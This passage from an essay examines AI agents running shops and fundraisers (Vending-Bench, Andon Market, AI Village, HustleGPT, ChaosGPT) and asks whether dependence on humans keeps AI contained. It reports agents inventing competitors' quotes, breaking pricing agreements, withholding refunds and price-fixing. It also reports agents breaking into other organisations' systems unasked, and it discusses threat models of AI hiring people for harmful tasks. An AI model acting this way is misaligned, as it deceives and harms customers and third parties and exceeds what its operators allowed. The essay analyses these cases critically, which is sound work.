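Because so many things changed at once, the results cannot show how much of the improvement came from the models. The shop also still depended on people to deliver the goods, fill the shelves and step in when something went wrong. For example, a colleague pointed out that a deal Claudius was about to make for onions would break a 1958 US law. When staff persuaded Claudius that a man named Mihir had been elected chief executive, the organisers had to take back control.

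Andon Labs ran similar machines in other offices. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven machines with more than $14,000 in sales and says the company helped with ordering and restocking for a fee. The shops' real profit depends partly on whether the fee covers that labour. Less friendly customers could also ruin the business. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that a machine at the Wall Street Journal went bankrupt after reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock.

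### What a simulated business leaves out

Andon Labs had built a simulated version, called Vending-Bench, before the office shop. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an online summary of the current version, the agent pays a fee of $2 a day and goes bankrupt after missing ten daily payments. It searches for products, negotiates with suppliers by email and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and some deliveries never arrive. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the score is the money left after a year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would reach about $63,000.

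In the latest round, in the summer of 2026, three models ran competing machines on the same simulated street and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. That balance can't be fairly compared with the $63,000 estimate, because the competing machines shared customers.

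Some of the profit came from behaviour that might harm a real business. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes, broke 11 pricing agreements and paid $8.54 in refunds across six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. TechRepublic adds that GPT-5.6 Sol "still won", which is hard to reconcile with the average balances unless it refers to a single run.

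Newer models do not necessarily finish with higher balances, nor does a higher balance necessarily mean better conduct. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that scored worse than its predecessors but behaved better, although it still took part in some price-fixing.

The refunds show the main weakness of a simulation. A real shop that withheld refunds would lose many customers and could end up in court, but in a simulation these things happen only if the programmers have included them. The same is true of an obscure law about onions or a customer who lies about an election. A simulation also cannot show how much a real business gains from people who come to see an AI run it.

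A great advantage of simulations is that they can be repeated. Five runs show whether a result was luck, whereas each real shop opens once, in one place, with one set of customers. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs co-founder Petersson (2026) describes turning the operating histories of real businesses into repeatable tests. This could make the simulations more realistic, though the customers in a recorded history can't react to decisions the business didn't make.

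### Shops with rent and staff

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market and put an agent named Luna in charge. Luna had $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, designed the logo and hired two people. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), the founders signed the lease and helped with permits. Andon Labs also legally employs the two workers and guarantees their pay. Luna failed to schedule anyone for the opening day, then got one employee to come in at the last minute.

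Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, responded to a request for logs that separated human decisions from the agent's. According to the post, Luna made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asked a human "Board" for help with broken tools, missing capabilities and strategic questions. This is more informative than anything Fall published about his influence on GPT-4. But the account comes from the party whose independence is in question, so a full log would be better evidence.

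Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) put the shop's rent at $7,500 a month. The trade article *When an AI agent opens a new store* put its revenue in the first weeks at $2,000. Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU that this was unlikely (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). In September, a news report linked on Slashdot described the shop as having no customers and losing money fast.

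The founders had not expected the shop to make much money, and told Observer that they wanted to find out what an agent could handle. Barmann (2026), reporting on Luna's decision to fire an employee in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, thought the shop had no clear purpose except to market Andon Labs, and conceded that the coverage served the company's interests. If Barmann is right about the shop's purpose, its publicity may be worth more than the goods it sells, as Fall's publicity was worth more than his kitchen gadgets.

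Andon Labs' café in Stockholm sold more but spent its budget quickly. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona, the agent in charge, arranged electricity and internet, advertised jobs, secured a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers, then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) adds that Mona bought 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff warned that they would probably explode.

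An Andon Labs employee thought Mona lost access to earlier orders once they no longer fitted into the text it could process at one time. ChaosGPT, which had a much smaller memory, had a similar weakness. The café's early losses included set-up costs and covered only about four weeks, so they do not prove that it would fail. Still, the baristas had to catch mistakes that an ordinary manager would not have made.

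### The AI Village's two fundraisers

The AI Village is a continuing public experiment in which several agents, each with its own computer, pursue a goal together while people watch online. In 2025 the goal was to raise money for charity. Tekofsky, in *Season 1 Recap*, reports that the agents worked for about two hours a day over 30 days and raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. The most successful agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which created the first donation page, opened a Twitter account and sent out a press release.

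People could talk to the agents, which sometimes helped and sometimes got in the way. One person pointed out that Claude was trying to thank donors at an email address it had made up. Others distracted the agents with requests for games and cat videos. *AI agents raised $2,000 for EA charities*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculated that each agent had raised $8.27 per hour and guessed that running them had cost more than they raised. It also noted that helpful moderators had been involved.

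When the organisers repeated the fundraiser in 2026 with more capable models, it raised about a quarter as much. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) thinks the main reason was that fewer people followed along, since spectators had been the main source of donations the year before. Only the agents used the chat this time, and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The agents produced several websites and a promotional video, but aimed most of their publicity at other AI agents. On one small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

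At one point the agents had raised $320 from 12 people, according to *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*, a post by one of them, gemini-3-1-pro. The post corrects an earlier version, which mistakenly gave the previous year's total as $232 and reported that the new fundraiser had already beaten it.

This is the closest thing to a test of how much an audience contributes, and it supports the view that Fall's money depended on his audience. It is not a clean test, because the models, the chat rules and the public's interest all changed between the two years. In a comment on *Season recap of the village*, the organisers said they preferred to run the Village continuously rather than as a series of repeated experiments.

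### What agents can now do for themselves

Fall had to log in, pay and publish because GPT-4 couldn't do these things in ChatGPT. Agents can now do all three if someone gives them access. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was using its own Twitter account in 2025, and Luna could order stock with a company credit card in 2026. Luna also advertised a job on Indeed and interviewed applicants over Zoom. One applicant, Felix Johnson, asked whether he would ever speak to a human, and Luna told him he would not.

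An agent's access depends partly on its operator. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay, so that it would have to check with a person before every purchase. Websites can also keep agents out. In 2025 Reddit suspended one of the AI Village's agents for being a bot, and the Claude models declined to tick boxes saying they were not robots.

*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Andon Labs went from a vending machine to shops and cafés within a year. People still stack the shelves and make the coffee, and a person or company has to sign the lease and employ the staff.

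All of these agents were pursuing goals their operators had given them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed separate incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests without being asked to.

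## How much of the result belongs to the AI, and whether that is reassuring

Whether an AI system gained money or followers by itself depends on who chose the goal, who chose the means, who performed the act, and why other people gave money or attention. The answers can differ for a single event. The goal is the operator's overall aim, such as making money, and the means are the particular steps toward it. The act is whatever changed something outside the model's text, such as a payment or a published tweet.

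| Event | Who chose the goal? | Who chose the means? | Who performed the act? | Why did others give money or attention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying greengadgetguru.com | Fall | GPT-4, after Fall had ruled out manual labour | Fall paid. | They gave nothing. The seller sold a product. |
| First $100 investment | Fall | Fall's thread drew the investor. GPT-4 may have helped set the terms. | The investor sent the money and Fall accepted it. | Probably to take part in the experiment |
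| $65 advertisement | Fall | Fall or a would-be advertiser had the idea, Isenberg wrote the text, and GPT-4 approved. | Isenberg paid and Fall posted it. | To reach Fall's audience, and for fun |
| Developer's terms | Fall | The developer asked for a share. GPT-4 set it at 1.5% with a one-year cliff. | Fall passed on the offer and the developer accepted. | Probably to have a stake in a popular project |
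| First ChaosGPT tweet | The operator | The model, though the operator's goals mentioned social media | Probably the software, using an account that a person had opened | Few people saw it before the press coverage. |
| ChaosGPT's followers | The operator | The model planned to attract followers. Reporters spread the story. | Each follower | Mostly for the spectacle |

A person chose the goal every time. The AI systems had more influence over the means, but how much varied a lot. GPT-4 picked the exact share that the developer accepted, but it only approved an advertisement that Isenberg had already written. ChaosGPT's model had more freedom than GPT-4 to choose its next step, because the goal "destroy humanity" hardly narrows the options, and as far as the coverage shows, nobody told it to look up bombs.

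The two cases differ most in who acted. Fall or another person carried out every step of the HustleGPT experiment, while ChaosGPT's software ran its own searches and probably posted its own tweets. ChaosGPT still achieved little, because it could not make anyone follow it.

### Replacing the model or the person

We can also judge a contribution by imagining the event without it. Nobody ran these comparisons, so the answers are guesses, though some are easy to make.

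If Fall had openly followed a guide to making money online instead of GPT-4, the guide could well have recommended buying a cheap domain name and setting up an affiliate site, so he would have bought the domain much as he did. But a tweet about following a book would not have gone viral. Without that audience, few strangers would have offered him money, and he would have had little advertising space to sell.

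If a friend who knew about start-ups had secretly written all of GPT-4's messages, Fall's followers could not have told the difference, because only he saw the full exchange. The investors would still have paid, and the developer might have accepted the same 1.5%. So the money depended much more on people's belief that an AI was in charge than on what the AI wrote.

Unlike a printed guide, GPT-4 could respond to its user. Fall told The Startup Ideas Podcast that it gave different ideas to everyone who used his prompt, and a guide can't answer a counter-offer. He described it to Concha as the world's fastest intern. That is probably a better description than "boss", since GPT-4, like an intern, worked on whatever task somebody set.

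A human scriptwriter could have written ChaosGPT's tweets in a few minutes, and the press might have covered the account the same way if the operator had kept this secret. But the recording would have lost its value as evidence, because the attempt to deceive the helper is interesting only if software came up with it.

Software with a means of payment could have bought the domain name in Fall's place. It could also have carried messages between GPT-4 and the developer, since Fall did little more than relay them. The investment and the advertisement are harder to imagine without him. Isenberg sent the $65 partly because he knew Fall, and Fall already had followers to read the first tweet, while a new account run by software would have started with none.

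Once ChaosGPT was running, software handled most of the steps. Replacing the operator too would have required another program to choose the goals, and somebody would have had to start that program. An unmodified copy of Auto-GPT would probably have planned a blog, because its standard goals were about business.

These comparisons also suggest that it makes no sense to ask what percentage of Fall's success belongs to the AI. Fall would have attracted almost none of his new audience without GPT-4, and GPT-4 would have had no audience without Fall. If each gets credit for everything that would disappear without it, their shares add up to almost 200%.

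### A prop, a decision-maker or a warning

Fall's critics thought he used GPT-4 mainly for publicity. Landymore wrote that the project "reeks more of a marketing stunt" than of a plausible example of how to start a business. *What is HustleGPT?*, an explainer from the software company WalkMe, argues more narrowly that Fall's promotion on Twitter probably brought in the investors, so the AI did not generate the funds. The Hustle also doubted that the investments would have come without the hype.

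Some of Fall's remarks support them. He told Isenberg that a friend had urged him a year or so earlier to make videos, grow an audience and share his story online, and that the experiment was as big a push in that direction as he had ever had. He also called making $100,000 with a chatbot "incredibly insignificant" compared with starting a conversation about people and AI working together. But Fall also said that he wrote the first tweet for his friends, so the project may not have started as a publicity campaign, even if it became one.

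The critics go too far, because GPT-4's answers did settle some things, including the page layout and a developer's pay.

Isenberg made the best case for treating GPT-4's choices as real decisions. When Fall said that he acted on GPT-4's recommendation or "by its command", Isenberg asked whether the real world didn't work the same way, since a human boss also tells other people what to do. A chief executive who has an assistant send a letter has still made the decision in it. GPT-4 produced the developer's terms and both sides accepted them, so a different answer from GPT-4 would have changed the deal.

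Fall thought the comparison between GPT-4 and a human boss was flawed because a boss usually keeps most of the money, whereas GPT-4 could not hold a bank account, so the person using it kept the profit. GPT-4 also could not check Fall's work, withhold his pay or dismiss him, as a boss can. Stone was gloomier about who would profit, and suggested that the people starting these ventures could become gig workers while a few very wealthy people gained the most.

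ChaosGPT's model had a little more independence. The Decoder wrote that once the program had its name, character and goals, "it acts autonomously". This is a fair description of the searches, which nobody had to approve one by one, but the operator could still end the run at any time.

Other writers cared less about what the two systems had done than about what might come next. IFLScience mentioned more capable successors and people who would use the technology for their own goals. In *On AutoGPT*, Mowshowitz focused on the people. He thought ChaosGPT at least partly explained why an AI would want to destroy humanity, which is that "humans are going to tell it to do that". He also worried that a powerful enough agent might take control to achieve well-meant goals, such as ending world hunger or delivering coffee at eight every morning no matter what.

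Yet Mowshowitz welcomed experiments with Auto-GPT. He argued that people would turn language models into agents whatever anyone advised, so it was better to start while the models were weak. Agents would then become more capable gradually, and people would get warnings and chances to correct mistakes. He discussed one possible warning sign, an agent that makes a profit by itself, and asked how far such an agent would be from seeking more resources and power. HustleGPT was nowhere near making a profit by itself, because it needed Fall for every step.

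*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) also treated ChaosGPT as a lesson about operators. It discussed ChaosGPT under malicious use, as an example of people deliberately creating rogue AIs, rather than in its chapter on losing control of AI. It called ChaosGPT "merely a warning" because the system could not successfully make long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread, but also described it as "a glimpse" of the risks that more advanced rogue AIs could pose in the near future.

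Their description makes ChaosGPT sound more impressive than the recording does. They wrote that it "compiled research on nuclear weapons", but the video shows only a web search and a note about the Tsar Bomba. They also wrote that the project had bypassed the AI's safety filters, apparently meaning GPT-4's, but the program may have run on GPT-3.5, and its helper refused to cooperate. The warning still holds, because it is about what a better system could do with the same instructions.

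A commenter on the forum LessWrong made a similar point under the post *“GPT agents” are cool experiments, but the demos look sort of fake?*. The comment compares ChaosGPT with an 1895 film of an approaching train that is said to have sent its audience running. Neither was dangerous, but the commenter thought the mechanism behind AutoGPT, unlike the film, was "only harmless for now".

Fall told Isenberg that an agent able to act on its own behalf, with making money as its only directive, could have "potentially catastrophic" implications. He felt safe running his own experiment because HustleGPT could act only through him. Hendrycks and his co-authors saw ChaosGPT as harmless for a different reason, its lack of ability, but a better model can make such a system dangerous. A system that needs a person to act for it can also become dangerous when somebody gives it tools, or when enough people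 are willing to do what it asks.

### The argument from human dependence

Fall's reason for feeling safe suggests a general argument:

1. Every gain in the two cases passed through a willing human.
2. People can refuse to help a system that needs willing humans.
3. Therefore, people can contain such systems.

Both results depended largely on people's choices. Every dollar HustleGPT received came from somebody who chose to send it, and people chose to follow ChaosGPT. But by turning on continuous mode, ChaosGPT's operator approved the program's steps without knowing what they would be, and so had no chance to refuse particular ones beforehand.

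The claim also covers only gains, such as money that an investor must agree to hand over. An AI can do harm without the victim's agreement, as when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems in 2026.

People can refuse, as Fall did when he turned down the lawnmower. His experiment ended when he stopped sending messages, and OpenAI could have closed the API account that ChaosGPT relied on. But Fall could end his experiment because it depended on him. A system that can ask thousands of people needs only a few of them to agree. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise argue that if many people have access to a dangerous technology, one of them can do great damage with it, even if most of the others never would.

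People were also quick to offer money and work. The Asia Business Daily reported that Fall received many offers to invest by direct message, and Fall said freelancers had "reached out to work for" HustleGPT. None of these people could check what he would do with the money.

RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks, opened in February 2026 and attracted far more volunteers. It had 130 applicants after the first night, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) cites the platform's own figure of 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), an agent can search for people on the site, offer a payment, accept an applicant, inspect the evidence of finished work and release the money. The agent does not need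 a human liaison like Fall to find workers.

But registering is easier than doing a job, and many people may have signed up out of curiosity. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described the site as probably a joke. One task paid $100 for standing in a crowded place with a sign saying an AI had paid for it.

This supports a good reply to the worry about volunteers: they were joining a harmless show run by a person. Fall used his own name, appeared on CNN and had told GPT-4 to do nothing illegal. Someone who sends him $100 for fun has not shown that they would help a dangerous machine. ChaosGPT, whose announced goal was to eliminate humanity, apparently got no money or labour from anyone, though its reported tweets contained no request for either.

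The reply works only if people can tell a harmless project from a dangerous one. ChaosGPT made this easy by stating its aims in public. A more capable system with a harmful goal would be more likely to succeed if its project looked harmless, as HustleGPT's Green Gadget Guru did.

The people it hired might also see only a small part of the plan. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a pyramid in which users give tasks to agents, which delegate them to hired people. Someone at the bottom might be paid $20 to photograph the entrance of an office building. The request could come from an estate agent or a burglar, and the photographer would have little reason to refuse it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* reports that an analysis of tasks posted on RentAHuman found credential fraud, impersonation and reconnaissance among them. It also warns that people who supervise agents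 can get used to their requests, misunderstand the risk, or approve a recommendation because the agent sounds confident.

The pyramid usually has a person at the top who can be held legally responsible. Hendrycks and his co-authors also suggest checking customers' identities before giving them access to dangerous capabilities, and making developers liable for harm. A few companies would then have to do much of the refusing, instead of thousands of strangers who each know very little. These measures would work less well against an operator who runs a freely available model on his own computer.

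Another problem is that users may not want an AI system to depend on them. In the interview where Fall explained why he felt safe, Isenberg asked him what GPT-4 lacked. Fall wished that it could act on a user's behalf, for example by finding a flight and a hotel and paying for them with a stored card. He most wanted to remove the limit that made him feel safe, and developers have since removed much of it.

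Some writers point to a much larger dependence, on the people who run power grids and make computer chips. The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI system that killed these people would destroy what sustains it. The system might be able to learn their work, but it would have to test this first or risk its future on untested skills. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate on the subject, one participant says that today's humanoid robots are nowhere near as good as people at handling objects. Another answers that if AI becomes good enough to operate the existing robots, many may already be available, because factories make about 10,000 a year and production is growing.

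Depending on people for services such as electricity might give an AI system a reason to keep them alive, but it gives those people little power to refuse the system anything. An engineer at a power station cannot cut the power to one harmful program without also cutting it to many customers, and probably does not know that the program exists.

A system might also need very few people to carry out a particular harmful act. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* imagines a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. It argues that if this would be worrying, so is a large number of AIs without bodies. If Anyone Builds It's *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?* suggests that a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. Both arguments concern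 systems far more capable than those of 2023, and nobody has tested either.

The reassuring argument is strongest in Fall's case, because he read GPT-4's instructions before carrying them out and would have been hard to replace. ChaosGPT's operator could stop the program but had chosen not to check each step. A stranger on RentAHuman can turn down a job but may not know what it is for, and the agent can offer a refused job to someone else.
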